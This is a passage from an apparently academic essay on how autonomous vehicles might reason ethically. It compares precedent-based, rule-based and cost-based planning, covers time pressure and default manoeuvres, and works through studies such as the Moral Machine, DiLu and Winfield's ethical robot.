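| The same, with principles about swerving and illegal crossing | 76.3% |
| Neural network | 77.4% |

When a pregnant woman was crossing illegally and a cat legally, 78 per cent of participants saved the woman, but the fourth version of the model predicted 41 per cent. When an old man was crossing legally and a boy illegally, 35 per cent saved the old man, against a prediction of 65 per cent. Agrawal and colleagues then added principles for six types of contrast, including humans against animals and old against young, which raised the model's accuracy to 77.1 per cent, almost as high as the neural network's. The model still overestimated how strongly participants favour humans over animals when all the humans are criminals.

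These numbers measure how well a formula predicts votes. No formula could reach 100 per cent, because participants disagreed about the same dilemmas. A high score also doesn't justify building the formula into a vehicle. The votes favour the young over the old, and German law forbids vehicles to apply that preference. The fitted system also doesn't follow precedents in Horty's sense, because it never looks up a case and the votes don't include reasons that a planner could test against a new situation.

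### Driving models that retrieve similar situations

Some recent driving systems look up past cases while driving. DiLu, which Licheng Wen and colleagues published in 2023, uses a large language model to drive in a simple highway simulation. The system describes the traffic in words, searches a memory for the most similar descriptions, and gives them to the language model along with the reasoning and decisions stored with them. After a crash, a second model identifies the mistake and stores a corrected version of the reasoning and decision. With 40 stored experiences, DiLu did better than a reinforcement-learning planner trained on hundreds of thousands of simulated drives.

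RAG-Driver (Yuan and colleagues, 2024) takes a video and retrieves similar clips with written explanations of what the driver did. It then produces a description of the action, a justification for it, and a forecast of speed and direction. Retrieval improved its explanations, and the system also coped with footage from London after training on American roads. RealDrive (Ding and colleagues, 2025) retrieves recorded human trajectories and uses the closest one as the starting point for a new plan. RealDrive reports 40 per cent fewer collisions on recorded Waymo data with retrieval than without it.

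These systems are structurally closer to case-based reasoning than GenEth or the Moral Machine models are, and DiLu covers all five steps. But they mostly lack moral verdicts. A clip in RAG-Driver's memory records what a driver did, but nobody has judged whether it was right. DiLu counts a decision as good if no crash follows, so passing a child at half a metre would be stored as a success. Adding verdicts and reasons to the stored cases would take only a modest change to the software, but people would have to do a great deal of work to judge the cases.

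### Whether trolley judgements can serve as precedents

Philosophers have spent decades collecting judgements about trolley cases, which look like a ready-made stock of precedents for crashes. Norbert Paulo, Kirchmair's co-author, defends using them. Königs (2022), in *Of trolleys and self-driving cars*, sets out the argument from analogy that Paulo has developed:

1. Sacrificing one person to save several is impermissible in a certain trolley case.
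2. No morally relevant difference separates that case from a certain crash.
3. The same sacrifice is therefore impermissible in the crash.

An argument of the same form can show that a sacrifice is permissible. Paulo accepts that crashes rarely resemble trolley cases closely enough for such arguments to apply, but he also uses judgements about trolley cases indirectly, to test principles. If a proposed principle for vehicles gives the wrong answer in a familiar trolley case, that is a reason to reject it, even if philosophers cannot yet explain why the answer is wrong.

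Königs thinks the second premise almost always fails. Crashes involve uncertainty, other people's reactions and questions of responsibility, all of which matter morally. He agrees with Keeling that a sound principle behind the trolley judgements would also apply to traffic, but he doubts there is one.

Königs doubts that the Moral Machine results have much bearing on what vehicles should do, because of a pattern in people's judgements about trolley cases. Most people would divert a trolley from five people towards one, but would not push a heavy man off a footbridge to stop it, and philosophers still disagree about why. The psychologist Joshua Greene made the difference harder to explain when he found that most people would pull a switch to drop the man through a trapdoor onto the track. It is difficult to see how pushing and dropping him could differ morally. Königs concludes that people's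 judgements about such cases respond to morally arbitrary features, and that their judgements about similar crashes deserve no more trust.

Königs would instead rely on more general judgements, such as that killing fewer people is better than killing more, or that drivers must not shift risk onto pedestrians and cyclists. One could reply that general judgements only condense judgements about cases. He answers that they would then draw on a very large number of cases, and that sacrificial dilemmas are a tiny and unrepresentative part of these.

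Hooker and Kim, who derive rules from what it means to act for a reason, reject moral intuition more broadly. They say that an intuition is not an argument and that irrelevant details of a situation can change it. Developers build autonomous vehicles largely because human error causes crashes, so it would be odd to rely on human intuition for the vehicles' ethics. Where ethicists disagree, a system that learns from their consensus has nothing to learn from. The Andersons reply that a machine should not be allowed to choose in such cases. Hooker and Kim answer that not choosing is also a choice, and they are right about a vehicle that is already moving.

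Their argument from human error is weaker. Drivers crash because they are tired, drunk, distracted or too slow, and a panel that reviews a recording at leisure has none of these problems. Königs's argument is stronger, but he limits it to sacrificial dilemmas and accepts that judgements about other kinds of case may be reliable. The pavement scene falls between the two kinds, because nobody is sacrificed but the scene involves small probabilities, which Königs says people handle badly.

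General judgements also need to be checked against cases. Königs finds it plausible that killing somebody who has broken a traffic rule is more permissible than killing somebody who has not. This seems plainly wrong when the rule-breaker is a four-year-old running after a ball, but we need to judge that case to see it. Königs allows that such principles hold only other things being equal and that applying them takes judgement. A careful panel would supply that judgement, so his is a much stronger objection to using trolley verdicts as precedents than to using a case base of ordinary traffic.

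### Who judges the cases and what counts as similar

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes one way to build a large case base from a few examples. Experts choose the dimensions that matter, a language model varies the original cases along them, and people judge each variation. If their verdicts change when the user is an adult instead of a minor, the system can learn that this age difference matters. Applied to precedent B, the method would move the oncoming car from 50 metres away to 100, 150 and 200, and record the distance at which people begin to approve of moving out. The results would help define how close a car must be to count as "near", which cannot be determined from B alone.

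The experts have considerable power in this arrangement, because people can judge only the differences the experts thought to vary. Another problem is that a manufacturer's own panel can decide that its vehicle was right to cross a solid line but cannot make the crossing lawful. Precedents can excuse breaches of traffic law only if a legislature, regulator or court gives them legal force.

A case base can also be skewed by how its cases are collected and judged. Fleets record most of their incidents in the cities where they operate, and reviewers look at crashes and complaints far more often than at uneventful trips. A panel may never review a case in which a vehicle scared an old man on a crossing without touching him. Reviewers who know how an incident ended are also likely to judge the same decision more harshly if somebody got hurt. They could avoid this by watching the recording only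 up to the moment of decision. The Moral Machine's sample is skewed too, because its participants were people who found the game online and wanted to play it.

Even if the verdicts are fair, which precedents bind depends on how the cases are described. Suppose a panel has approved moving out for a pushchair near the kerb, and a vehicle now meets a child on a scooter. The precedent applies if both cases fall under "small child near the kerb", but not if the factors are "pushchair" and "scooter". In *The Role of Intermediate Factors in Explaining Precedential Constraint*, Bench-Capon discusses a result by Canavotto and Horty that generalises this point. Some cases are bound only when the model includes intermediate factors such as "small child near the kerb", and others only when it uses just the basic factors. He argues that only the basic factors should constrain the outcome, while the intermediate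 ones help to explain it. In traffic this would mean more work for the panel, which would have to judge pushchairs, scooters and tricycles separately.

Systems such as DiLu and RAG-Driver avoid choosing factors by turning each scene into a long list of numbers and retrieving the scenes whose numbers are closest. Which factors count then depends on how developers train the measure of closeness. RealDrive planned better when its developers trained retrieval for the planning task than when they used a general measure of resemblance. This matters morally because the scenes in Precedents A and B could look almost identical on camera, with the same street, people and solid line, except for a few distant pixels showing an oncoming car.

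## Combining the modes and choosing between them

None of the modes fully settled the pavement scene. Designers have proposed several ways to combine them, and every combination needs a way to determine which mode governs a particular choice.

### Rules as constraints and consequences as costs

Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, build their combination on optimal control, a method that engineers first developed for rockets. The controller predicts the vehicle's path at *N* points in time and picks the steering commands that minimise a cost such as

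*J* = *C*₁·Σ *e*(*i*)² + *C*₂·Σ |*δ*(*j*+1) − *δ*(*j*)|.

Here *e*(*i*) is the distance between the vehicle and its desired path at point *i*, and *δ* is the steering angle. Increasing *C*₂ makes the steering gentler but lets the vehicle drift further from the path. Gerdes and Thornton compare minimising such a cost to consequentialism and enforcing a hard constraint to deontology.

Gerdes and Thornton advise treating collisions as a constraint rather than assigning them a very high cost, such as a million times that of a change in steering angle. Weights of such different sizes can make the calculation unstable and lead to extreme steering. When no command satisfies every constraint, the solver lets the vehicle violate one but adds a very high cost for the violation, using what engineers call a slack variable. Different costs make the vehicle avoid pedestrians and cyclists first, other vehicles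 second and other objects third. Because the rules refer to collisions rather than injuries, the software has to classify objects but not estimate how badly each person would be hurt.

They treat traffic law as a cost because drivers do, for example when they exceed the limit by a few miles per hour or cross a double yellow line to pass a double-parked car. In one of their simulations, an obstacle blocks the vehicle's lane. If both lane boundaries are hard constraints, the vehicle stops and stays there, blocking the traffic behind it. If crossing the centre line has a low cost, the vehicle drives round the obstacle when nobody is coming. The Stanford thesis *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations* reports experiments with an autonomous vehicle on a similar road, with an obstruction and a double yellow line.

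If the vehicle weighs a penalty for breaking the law against the delay, a long enough delay will always justify crossing the line. An exception written into the rule, like the British one for overtaking slow cyclists, stays the same however long the delay.

The hierarchy of collisions can also produce a bad result. Suppose again that a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead while an oncoming car fills the other lane. If the vehicle brakes, it hits the pedestrian at about 9.5 m/s. The hierarchy requires it to swerve into the car instead, even if both cars are travelling at 15 m/s. The duty of care that Gerdes proposes elsewhere would forbid this, because the oncoming driver did nothing to cause the danger. Gerdes and Thornton accept that their rules will not always produce the best outcome, and think society might tolerate this in return for clarity. In their own, milder example, the vehicle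 causes heavy property damage to spare a pedestrian a minor injury.

When outcomes are uncertain, the constraint needs a probability threshold. If it forbids any possible collision in the pavement scene, the vehicle can only brake hard or move out of the lane. With a weight of 1 on lane keeping and 0.01 on flow and comfort, braking has a cost of 0.2725 and moving out has a cost of 1, so the vehicle makes an emergency stop beside people who will almost certainly stay on the pavement. If the constraint allows a collision probability of up to 0.005, the vehicle can hold its speed at a cost of zero. The planner then treats a probability of 0.004 the same as zero, unless the designer also includes the risk in the cost.

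Goodall, citing the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, notes that radiation protection already combines limits with optimisation. Exposure must be justified, each person has a dose limit, and operators try to reduce exposure further. But a radiation worker's dosimeter adds up exposure over a year, while a vehicle's planner only estimates risk over the next few seconds. If every passing vehicle is allowed to impose a risk of one in a million on a pedestrian, and 20,000 vehicles pass her in a year, her annual risk could reach about 2 per cent.

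### Tie-breakers and rankings drawn from precedents

Consequences can play a smaller part, as a tie-breaker between trajectories that the rules rank equally. Goodall proposes a similar approach with coarse rules: injury is preferable to death, property damage is preferable to injury, and the vehicle should give priority to protecting vulnerable road users. When two options would cause similar injuries, the vehicle uses a safety metric to choose between them. He suggests starting from the value-of-life estimates that doctors use to decide who receives an organ.

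The tie-breaker matters less often when the rules measure violations more finely. If a rule only records whether the vehicle hits a person, holding speed and braking tie when the pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead, because both hit the pedestrian. Comparing consequences then favours braking, since the impact is slower. A rule that uses the square of the impact speed already favours braking, and ties become rare.

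Precedents can supply the ranking. In precedent B, the panel gave a nearby oncoming car more weight than the people near the kerb. In precedent A, it gave those people, together with an empty lane, more weight than the solid line. A designer could turn these verdicts into a fixed order: distance from oncoming traffic, then distance from people on the pavement, then lane keeping. This order reproduces both verdicts. On the blind bend, however, the planner detects no oncoming car, so it records no violation of the top rule and crosses the solid line, though neither precedent requires it to.

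Verdicts can also help set weights, though usually only within a range. If a panel prefers moving out over an emergency stop in the pavement scene, and flow and comfort each have a weight of 0.01, the lane weight must be below 0.2725. Every positive value below this limit fits the verdict equally well, so somebody still has to pick one.

### Goodall's three phases

Goodall's coarse rules and safety metric form the first phase of a three-phase plan. Developers, lawyers, transport engineers and ethicists would agree on them and publish them, so that manufacturers could not quietly favour their own passengers. In the second phase, a neural network learns from simulations and from recordings of crashes and near-crashes. People rate how ethical each possible action is, without the time pressure of a real crash. The rules from the first phase stay in force as limits, and the network handles situations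 they do not cover. The third phase requires the software to express its decisions in natural language. Goodall compares the sequence to raising a child, whose parents enforce limits while the child learns to think about morals.

He starts with rules because a network trained on too narrow a set of cases can learn unintended morals. A manufacturer could also hide a preference for its own passengers in the network, and outsiders might notice only from long-term crash trends. But the rules guard against these dangers only in the situations they cover, and the network is meant to handle the rest.

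Until the network exists, a vehicle should "brake and evade" when the rules conflict or don't cover the situation. In the pavement scene, braking and evading are different trajectories, and braking makes it more likely that somebody enters the road. Goodall wrote in 2014 that the software for the second phase did not yet exist. Learned planners are now common, but systems such as DiLu and RAG-Driver still lack the moral scores that he wanted people to supply.

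### Publicly set goal functions

In all these designs, somebody has to choose the weights and limits. Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of automated vehicles*, want governments to choose them. They examined responses to a consultation by the Law Commission of England and Wales, which asked whether autonomous vehicles may ever exceed the speed limit or mount the pavement. Most respondents accepted mounting the pavement as a last resort to avoid a collision, a small majority accepted it to let an emergency vehicle pass, and about a third accepted it to keep traffic moving. Some respondents would never allow speeding, while others would allow it to finish overtaking, with suggested limits of 5 or 10 seconds.

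Reed and colleagues conclude that explicit rules cannot cover every such case and that a network cannot learn the missing values from driving data. They propose an ethical goal function, a formula written by people that the vehicle uses to evaluate how good or bad a course of events is. It can take account of the agent and the action as well as the outcome, so it need not be purely consequentialist. Legislators would adopt it after public consultation and trials in simulation, then revise it based on experience. An international body would set the framework and each country would choose its own values, so a vehicle might switch functions at a border. Manufacturers could still make one car sportier than another while keeping to the function, but owners could not alter the function.

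This proposal is more convincing about who should decide than about what to decide. Reed and colleagues provide no formula, and the respondents who disagreed about rules would probably disagree about weights too. A respondent who thinks a vehicle must never mount the pavement will want an enormous penalty for doing so. A legislature can legitimately settle that dispute by choosing the weights, but it could also do so by passing a rule.

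They also consider whether the function should guide all driving or only exceptional situations. Limiting it to exceptions would resemble the law for human drivers, who may mount the pavement in an emergency. But somebody would have to describe in advance the situations that justify switching to it, which are by definition unanticipated.

### When people accept breaking a rule

People often judge whether a situation justifies an exception without having a list of exceptions. Awad, Levine and colleagues studied this with the rule against cutting in line in *When is it acceptable to break the rules?* (2024). They recruited 407 people through Amazon's online labour market in 2020 and kept the answers of the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant read about a queue at a deli, a single bathroom or airport security. The 25 scenarios included a customer who has dropped his spoon and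 needs another, and a traveller whose flight leaves in 20 minutes.

Participants said whether cutting in was acceptable. They also estimated how it would affect the person who cut in, the first, middle and last person in the queue, and the queue as a whole. They then estimated how people would fare if everyone in that situation cut in, and finally how likely the situation was.

Acceptance of cutting in line varied by degrees across the scenarios, so a simple exception, such as allowing people to cut in if they don't want the main service, could not explain the pattern. Participants' verdicts correlated most strongly with their estimates of what would happen if everyone cut in, while the benefit to the person who cut in had no detectable influence. These correlations do not prove that the estimates produced the verdicts, since participants may have adjusted one to fit the other. Awad and colleagues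 found no detectable effect of question order, but they used a test for paired measurements even though different people saw each order.

Their model, the SEP-net, has three layers: the scenario, the participant's evaluations of it, and the verdict. A direct link from location to verdict represents quick rule-following, and the route through the evaluations represents slower thought. The simpler of two versions divides the answers to each evaluation question into four bands, looks up the most common verdict for that band, location and reason, and combines the results roughly by majority vote. The team trained each model on four fifths of the data and tested it on the rest, repeating this five times so that each fifth served once as the test set.

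| Model | Correct predictions | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| SEP-net with lookup tables | 78.7% | 0.02 s |
| XGBoost (many small decision trees) | 78.7% | 0.11 s |
| SEP-net with support vector machines | 78.3% | 0.26 s |
| Random forest | 76.5% | 0.30 s |
| Ensemble of 100 neural networks | 71.7% | 182 s |
| Single support vector machine | 71.2% | 6.2 s |

The reported precision and recall imply that always giving the more common verdict would have been right about 58 per cent of the time. The SEP-net only ties with XGBoost on accuracy, although the 2024 article claims that it outperforms its competitors. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2025), a short summary of the study, more accurately says that the SEP-net matches XGBoost and trains faster. The model's main advantage is that a person can read its structure.

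### Rules as cheap approximations of an agreement

Sydney Levine and colleagues explain such judgements with a theory they call resource-rational contractualism, which they developed further in 2025. Contractualism holds that an action is acceptable if the people it affects would agree to it under fair conditions. Working out such an agreement takes time and information, so people use easier methods that usually lead to the same answer. The easiest is to follow a familiar rule. If the rule fits badly, they can estimate who gains and who loses, or ask what would happen if everyone did the same. With more effort, they can imagine the negotiation or actually hold it. How much effort is worthwhile depends on the stakes and how likely the easier method is to go wrong.

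On this view, rules and consequences serve a common standard, which gives a designer a reason to switch between them. For example, "never cross a solid centre line" is a simple rule that everybody can accept on most roads. But if every vehicle on a narrow road crossed the line to overtake a very slow cyclist when the opposite lane was visibly clear, almost nobody would be worse off, so the affected people would probably agree to an exception. They would not agree to one on a blind bend. Rule 129 of the Highway Code already allows drivers to cross the line to pass a slow cyclist when the road is clear, so they don't have to work this out themselves.

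The question "What would happen if everyone did this?" suits a fleet particularly well, because a software update can make thousands of vehicles do the same thing. It differs slightly from Hooker and Kim's generalization test, which is about whether a plan would remain possible, not whether people would be worse off.

The queue study supports a weaker claim than this. Its participants judged delays and inconvenience, not risks of death. They also judged people who broke a rule, and might be less forgiving of a machine that did so. People in a queue can hear an excuse and object to it, whereas a pedestrian cannot refuse the risk from a passing car. The model used each participant's own estimates of the effects, but a vehicle would have to estimate them from its sensor data. Finally, predicting what people accept does not establish what they would agree to under fair conditions, since they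 may underestimate a danger or overlook someone exposed to it.

### Whether the modes are really distinct

A sceptic might say that there is nothing to switch between, because the modes are only different notations for the same choices. For a fixed set of options, a short proof supports this. Take a finite set of trajectories and a strict ranking of rules. For each rule *j*, let *d*ⱼ be the smallest non-zero difference between any two trajectories and *D*ⱼ the largest. Give the lowest rule a weight of 1, then work upwards and choose each weight so that

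*w*ⱼ·*d*ⱼ > Σ *w*ᵢ·*D*ᵢ, summed over all rules *i* below *j*.

If *x* ranks above *y*, then *x* does better on the highest rule on which they differ. This lowers its weighted sum by at least *w*ⱼ·*d*ⱼ relative to *y*, and all the lower rules together cannot raise it by as much. So *x* also has the lower weighted sum.

In the pavement scene, suppose that somebody enters the road whatever the vehicle does, and that flow ranks above comfort. Weights of 5 for collision, 118 for lane keeping, 7 for flow and 1 for comfort satisfy the condition. The total penalty is then 117.25 for braking hard, 118 for moving out, about 887 for slowing gently and 1,125 for holding speed, which is the same order that the ranking gives.

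*Ethics2vec* (2025) applies a similar idea in reverse. It takes a control law, such as one that sets a self-driving car's speed, and assumes the law minimises a weighted sum of ethical criteria, even if engineers wrote it as a set of rules. It then derives conditions the weights must meet. Philosophers do something comparable when they "consequentialise" a moral theory by rewriting its verdicts as a ranking of outcomes.

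The weighted sum and the ranking can stop agreeing when a new option appears. Suppose the planner also generates a trajectory that moves only 0.9 metres out of the lane and still avoids the collision. Its weighted sum is 106.2, now the lowest, but the ranking still selects braking. A higher lane weight would restore agreement in this case, but moving out by 0.1 or 0.01 metres would require a still higher one, and no finite weight works for every possible distance. Rounding distances to the nearest centimetre would help but require very large weights. If each priority level needed a weight 100 times that of the level below, a dozen levels would span a factor of 10²². Standard computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so the contributions of the lowest-priority rules could be lost to rounding error.

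Ranking and weighing can also require different forecasts. A planner that uses the ranking can stop as soon as one trajectory remains. In the example, it selects braking after checking collisions and lane keeping, without calculating delay or comfort. A weighted sum generally needs all four measurements, and an error in any of them can change the result. Errors in lower rules affect the ranking only if the planner reaches them, but a tiny error in the collision forecast, which comes first, can override everything else.

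The ranking is also easier to inspect than the weights. It shows plainly that collisions come before lane keeping. The equivalent weights are 5 for collisions and 118 for lane keeping, which seem to put lane keeping first. The collision weight is smaller because the collision rule measures squared speeds in the hundreds, while the lane rule measures metres. A regulator would need to know the units and the range of possible violations to interpret the weights, and could not work them out by observing the vehicle. Its choice to brake rather than move out shows only that the lane weight exceeds 15 times the flow weight plus 12.25 times the comfort weight. A planner that found a precedent for braking could make the same choice.

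### The switch as a moral choice

If the modes do differ, the choice between them needs a justification. Suppose a planner follows its rules until compliance would cause an expected harm above some threshold, and then weighs consequences. Critics can object that the rules do not determine the threshold, since it marks the point where they stop applying. If consequences determine it, the rules are only a shortcut for weighing consequences. Otherwise, the most important choice would come from outside both modes, with no explanation.

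Such a choice can easily go unnoticed among engineering details. *When is it right and good for an intelligent autonomous vehicle* (2019) describes a controller that decides whether a vehicle should take over from its driver. The controller receives one verdict on whether taking over would be right or wrong and another on whether it would be good or bad. If taking over is both right and good, the vehicle does so, and if it is both wrong and bad, it does not. When the verdicts conflict, the result depends on curves that convert each verdict into a degree. The article gives the shapes of some of these curves only as examples.

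Slack variables avoid an arbitrary threshold, because the planner compares the penalties for violating constraints only when no trajectory satisfies them all. Suppose avoiding collisions and staying in the lane are both constraints, and a pedestrian is certain to enter the road. At 25 metres, the vehicle can satisfy both by braking. At 24 metres, braking ends in an impact at 3 m/s, so the planner compares the penalty for that impact with the penalty for leaving the lane. Each added rule makes such conflicts more likely, so a longer rulebook may leave more decisions to the penalties.

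Defenders of combined designs can reply that a planner with a single mode has the same problem. Somebody chose that mode, and neither a rulebook nor a cost function contains the reason for using it. Somebody also has to choose the weights if a planner averages over moral theories instead of switching between them. The justification has to come from the designers, or from a legislature that instructs them, and they can appeal to considerations the vehicle never processes. They might argue that people affected by the switch would agree to it, that perception is too unreliable for finer calculations, or that the public needs to predict what vehicles will do.

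This seems right, but it applies only to a switch that somebody has made explicit. A designer who publishes a threshold can give reasons for it and show which cases fall on either side. If a network has learned when to set a rule aside, nobody chose the threshold, and the developers can defend only how they trained the network.

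## Deciding under time pressure

A designer may have a planner switch to a faster mode because it has no time for a slower one. Whether lack of time is a good reason to switch depends on the consequences of a delay and on which calculations take the time.

### What a delay costs

In the pavement scene, an emergency stop from 15 m/s at 4.5 m/s² takes up all of the 25 metres available. If braking starts *d* seconds late, the vehicle first covers 15*d* metres at full speed, and the square of its speed when it reaches the pedestrians is

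*v*² = 225 − 2·4.5·(25 − 15*d*) = 135*d*.

On a dry road many cars can brake at about 8 m/s². At that rate the vehicle stops in about 14 metres, which leaves 0.73 seconds to spare.

| Delay | Distance covered before braking | Impact speed, braking at 4.5 m/s² | Impact speed, braking at 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 m | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 s | 1.5 m | 3.7 m/s | 0 |
| 0.5 s | 7.5 m | 8.2 m/s | 0 |
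| 1 s | 15 m | 11.6 m/s | 8.1 m/s |

The vehicle can also wait briefly before moving out of its lane. If it accelerates sideways at 3 m/s² and then slows its sideways motion at the same rate, it shifts by 1 metre in about 1.15 seconds, while travelling about 17 metres. It therefore has to start within half a second.

Because these options expire at different times, a delay can change which one is best. With weights of 10 on collisions, 1 on lane keeping and 0.01 on flow and comfort, the weighted sum favoured an emergency stop, at 0.2725 against 1 for moving out. If the vehicle brakes hard, the probability that somebody enters the road is 0.02, so each second of delay adds 10 × 0.02 × 135 = 27 to the sum for stopping. After 27 milliseconds, moving out has the lower sum. Under the strict ranking, any delay makes moving out the better option, because a late stop risks a collision and moving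 out does not.

Many planners take longer than 27 milliseconds to complete a cycle. A planner should therefore start its calculation from where the vehicle will be when the calculation ends. Otherwise it may choose a stop that is no longer possible by then.

Waiting can also be useful. A vehicle that can brake at 8 m/s² can hold its speed for 0.7 seconds, see whether anyone turns towards the road, and still stop in time. Holding its speed also avoids slowing down, which could invite someone to cross. But waiting that long leaves no margin, so a damp patch of road could cause a collision.

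### What each mode has to compute

Some rules are quick to check. The planner can tell from the trajectory itself whether the car would leave its lane or brake uncomfortably hard, and the RSS formula for a safe following distance needs only a few measurements. A rule against collisions takes longer to check because the planner has to forecast where other road users will be.

Weighing consequences requires those forecasts as well as estimates of probability and harm. Goodall adds that the planner also needs a measure of confidence in its estimates, based on the quality of the sensor data. He considers the possible outcomes and their probabilities the most technically complex part of the calculation, and the severity of each outcome the most morally difficult. Designers can settle the severities years in advance, so the vehicle has to estimate only the probabilities on the road.

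The number of forecasts grows quickly. With 100 trajectories, 20 road users and 50 moments, a planner has 100,000 pairs of positions to compare, even if it considers only one future for each road user. If ten road users could each do one of three things, there are 59,049 combinations of actions. Planners usually sample these combinations because they cannot check them all.

A planner that samples scenarios can miss a rare but important danger. In the pavement scene, the probability that somebody enters the road regardless of what the vehicle does is 0.001. A planner that samples 200 scenarios has an 82 per cent chance of missing this event, and holding speed then appears to carry no risk. It would need about 3,000 samples for a 95 per cent chance of including the event. Planners can reduce this problem by sampling rare, dangerous events more often and correcting the samples' weights afterwards.

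Comparing precedents takes little time. With Canavotto's shortcut, a computer can check a thousand of them in well under a millisecond. Most of the work comes earlier, when the software recognises the factors. It may need the same forecast as the other two modes to establish that an oncoming car is "near". Systems such as DiLu have an extra delay because a language model has to read the retrieved cases and write an answer.

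All three modes of reasoning require forecasting other people's movements, which takes a lot of computation. Replacing a cost function with a rulebook saves little time if the highest-priority rule concerns the probability of a collision, because estimating that probability requires the same forecast.

### Working out answers in advance

One remedy is to choose the responses before an emergency happens. Engineers in a laboratory can calculate the best response to many situations and store the answers in a table, and a panel can judge cases over several weeks. The vehicle then only has to identify its situation and look up the answer.

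The drawback is less attention to detail. A table with ten features and ten values for each would have ten billion entries, so engineers have to group situations together. Suppose one entry covers all distances from 20 to 30 metres. If the engineers cautiously assume 20 metres, they will calculate that braking at 4.5 m/s² ends in an impact at 6.7 m/s, and they may decide that the vehicle should move out of its lane. A vehicle 30 metres away would then leave its lane even though it could have stopped. The table may also have no column for a morally relevant feature of a person.

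A vehicle can avoid some of this by preparing during the trip. While the pedestrians are still 60 metres away, its planner could use the actual road width and pedestrian positions to work out one response if somebody steps out early and another if somebody steps out late. It would then need only to detect which event had occurred. This works only for events the planner has anticipated, which may not include a dog running out from behind a parked van.

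The vehicle can also gain time by approaching more slowly. At 12 m/s, it needs 16 metres to stop when braking at 4.5 m/s², so 9 of the 25 metres remain, which gives it three quarters of a second to decide. It should slow down early enough that the pedestrians don't take this as an invitation to cross. Passengers arrive slightly later, but the planner has time to assess who might get hurt. Much of the time pressure in an emergency therefore results from an earlier choice of speed.

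### Keeping a usable answer and discarding the rest

An anytime algorithm always has an answer available and keeps improving it until time runs out. Wongpiromsarn tested one for rulebooks in a simulated highway merge, where the vehicle had to enter a gap between two cars. The algorithm had 50 milliseconds per planning cycle. Her rulebook ranked avoiding collisions first, then not making the car behind brake hard, then keeping a three-second gap to the other cars, and finally comfort. Each rule had a threshold below which its risk counted as acceptable.

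The initial trajectory ignored the surrounding cars but satisfied the collision rule by chance. Within 0.7 milliseconds, the algorithm found a trajectory that also kept the car behind from braking too hard. After 22 milliseconds, it reached its final trajectory, which satisfied the first three rules but still caused some discomfort. It found nothing better in the remaining time.

These times exclude the calculation of risk, so they don't show how fast a complete planner would be. The algorithm requested about 370 risk evaluations, and each evaluation of the three traffic rules used 200 simulated scenarios, for a total of as many as 74,000 simulated merges. Ordinary hardware could not run that many in 50 milliseconds. Wongpiromsarn notes that a neural network usually replaces the simulation in practice, but her method does not yet account for the network's errors.

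The algorithm saves time by discarding whole groups of trajectories. It describes each trajectory with eight numbers and divides the range of possible values into boxes. It then calculates the risk *q* only at the centre *c* of a box. If *L* is the fastest rate at which the risk can change and *ρ* is the greatest distance from the centre to any point in the box, every trajectory *π* in the box satisfies

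*q*(*c*) − *L*·*ρ* ≤ *q*(*π*) ≤ *q*(*c*) + *L*·*ρ*.

Suppose the risk at the centre is 5, *L* is 2 and *ρ* is 1. Then no trajectory in the box can have a risk below 3. If the threshold is 1 and the planner has already found a trajectory with a risk of 2, it can discard the box without examining the other trajectories in it or calculating the comfort of any of them. A box that can't be discarded may contain both good and bad trajectories, so the algorithm splits it in half and repeats the test.

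This pruning by rank is fast because it ignores how well a discarded trajectory would satisfy the lower-ranked rules. The planner discards a trajectory that slightly exceeds the best available collision risk, even if it would have kept the car behind from having to brake hard. Strict ranking would reject that trajectory anyway, so the loss comes from the ranking rather than the time pressure. But the speed of the search also depends on *L*, which Wongpiromsarn estimated from sampled pairs of trajectories and then increased as a precaution. If the true value is even higher, the planner may discard the best trajectory by mistake.

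Interrupting the search creates a different moral problem, because the highest rules get the first share of the time and an early deadline mostly harms the interests that the lowest rules protect. That is acceptable when the lowest rule concerns comfort. If designers put the safety of animals there, whether a dog survives could depend on how busy the processor is. Two identical vehicles in identical situations might also act differently because one had less computing time. In Wongpiromsarn's test, the number of evaluations varied by 5 per cent between runs, but the answer stayed the same.

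### Default manoeuvres

When the vehicle cannot reach a decision in time, it can fall back on a default manoeuvre. The obvious candidate is braking, which Hölzer proposes as the default in a crash. Other drivers can learn to expect it, and the vehicle can start it without comparing options.

A default response is the same whoever is present and whatever the alternatives are. In the pavement scene, the vehicle would brake even if it had delayed so long that only moving out could avoid a collision. Braking is also a poor response if a heavy lorry is following closely and nobody is in front. Designers could make the default depend on one or two quick checks, such as whether the adjacent lane is clear, but each check takes time and may be wrong.

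Holding speed can be an accidental default. If a planner continues its previous trajectory until it finishes a new one, the vehicle keeps going at 15 m/s while the software calculates. The designers may never have thought of this as a choice, although it puts all the risk of slow computation on the pedestrians.

### A robot that could not choose between two others

More computing time does not help if a planner cannot settle on an answer. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, demonstrated this with small wheeled robots in a 2.2 by 1.8 metre arena, where a 60-centimetre square represented a hole. One robot, A, had to reach a goal without falling in. Other robots stood in for people and could not detect the hole.

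Every half second, a program called a consequence engine simulated about 30 possible actions for A, each over the next ten seconds, and predicted what would happen to A and the others. If every action left the others equally safe, A chose one that was safe for itself. Otherwise it chose an action that was least dangerous to the others, even if this put A at some risk. A could save one of the others by driving into its path, because that robot's own collision avoidance then turned it away from the hole.

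Robot A reached its goal safely whenever it was alone. When one other robot headed for the hole, A intercepted it in every run. Winfield and colleagues then sent two robots towards the hole from equal distances and repeated the test 33 times. A saved at least one of them in about 58 per cent of the runs, including 9 per cent in which it saved both, and saved neither in the rest.

In one of the failures, the engine gave neither robot priority, so A tried to rescue both at once and arrived too late for either. Winfield (2014), in *on internal models part 2 ethical robot*, describes such a run as having "really great dithering". A's controller kept no memory of its earlier choices, so nothing committed it to the robot it had started towards. The successes depended largely on chance. The robots did not start at exactly the same places and times, and A sometimes detected one danger before the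 other. After saving the first robot, it occasionally had time to reach the second.

A human rescuer would probably pick either one and act. A's rule gave it no reason to prefer one robot over the other, which is morally defensible, but A also had no way to act when the two were tied. A random choice at the start would have treated both robots equally and saved more robots.

*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) describes the engine's original scores as a weighted sum of the robot's distance from its goal, the danger to each party and the robot's distance from the humans. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) recounts how a 2015 project replaced these scores with logical comparisons of how severe an outcome was and whether a human or a robot suffered it. This made the engine's choice easier to verify, but the comparison still results in a tie when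 two humans are in equal danger.

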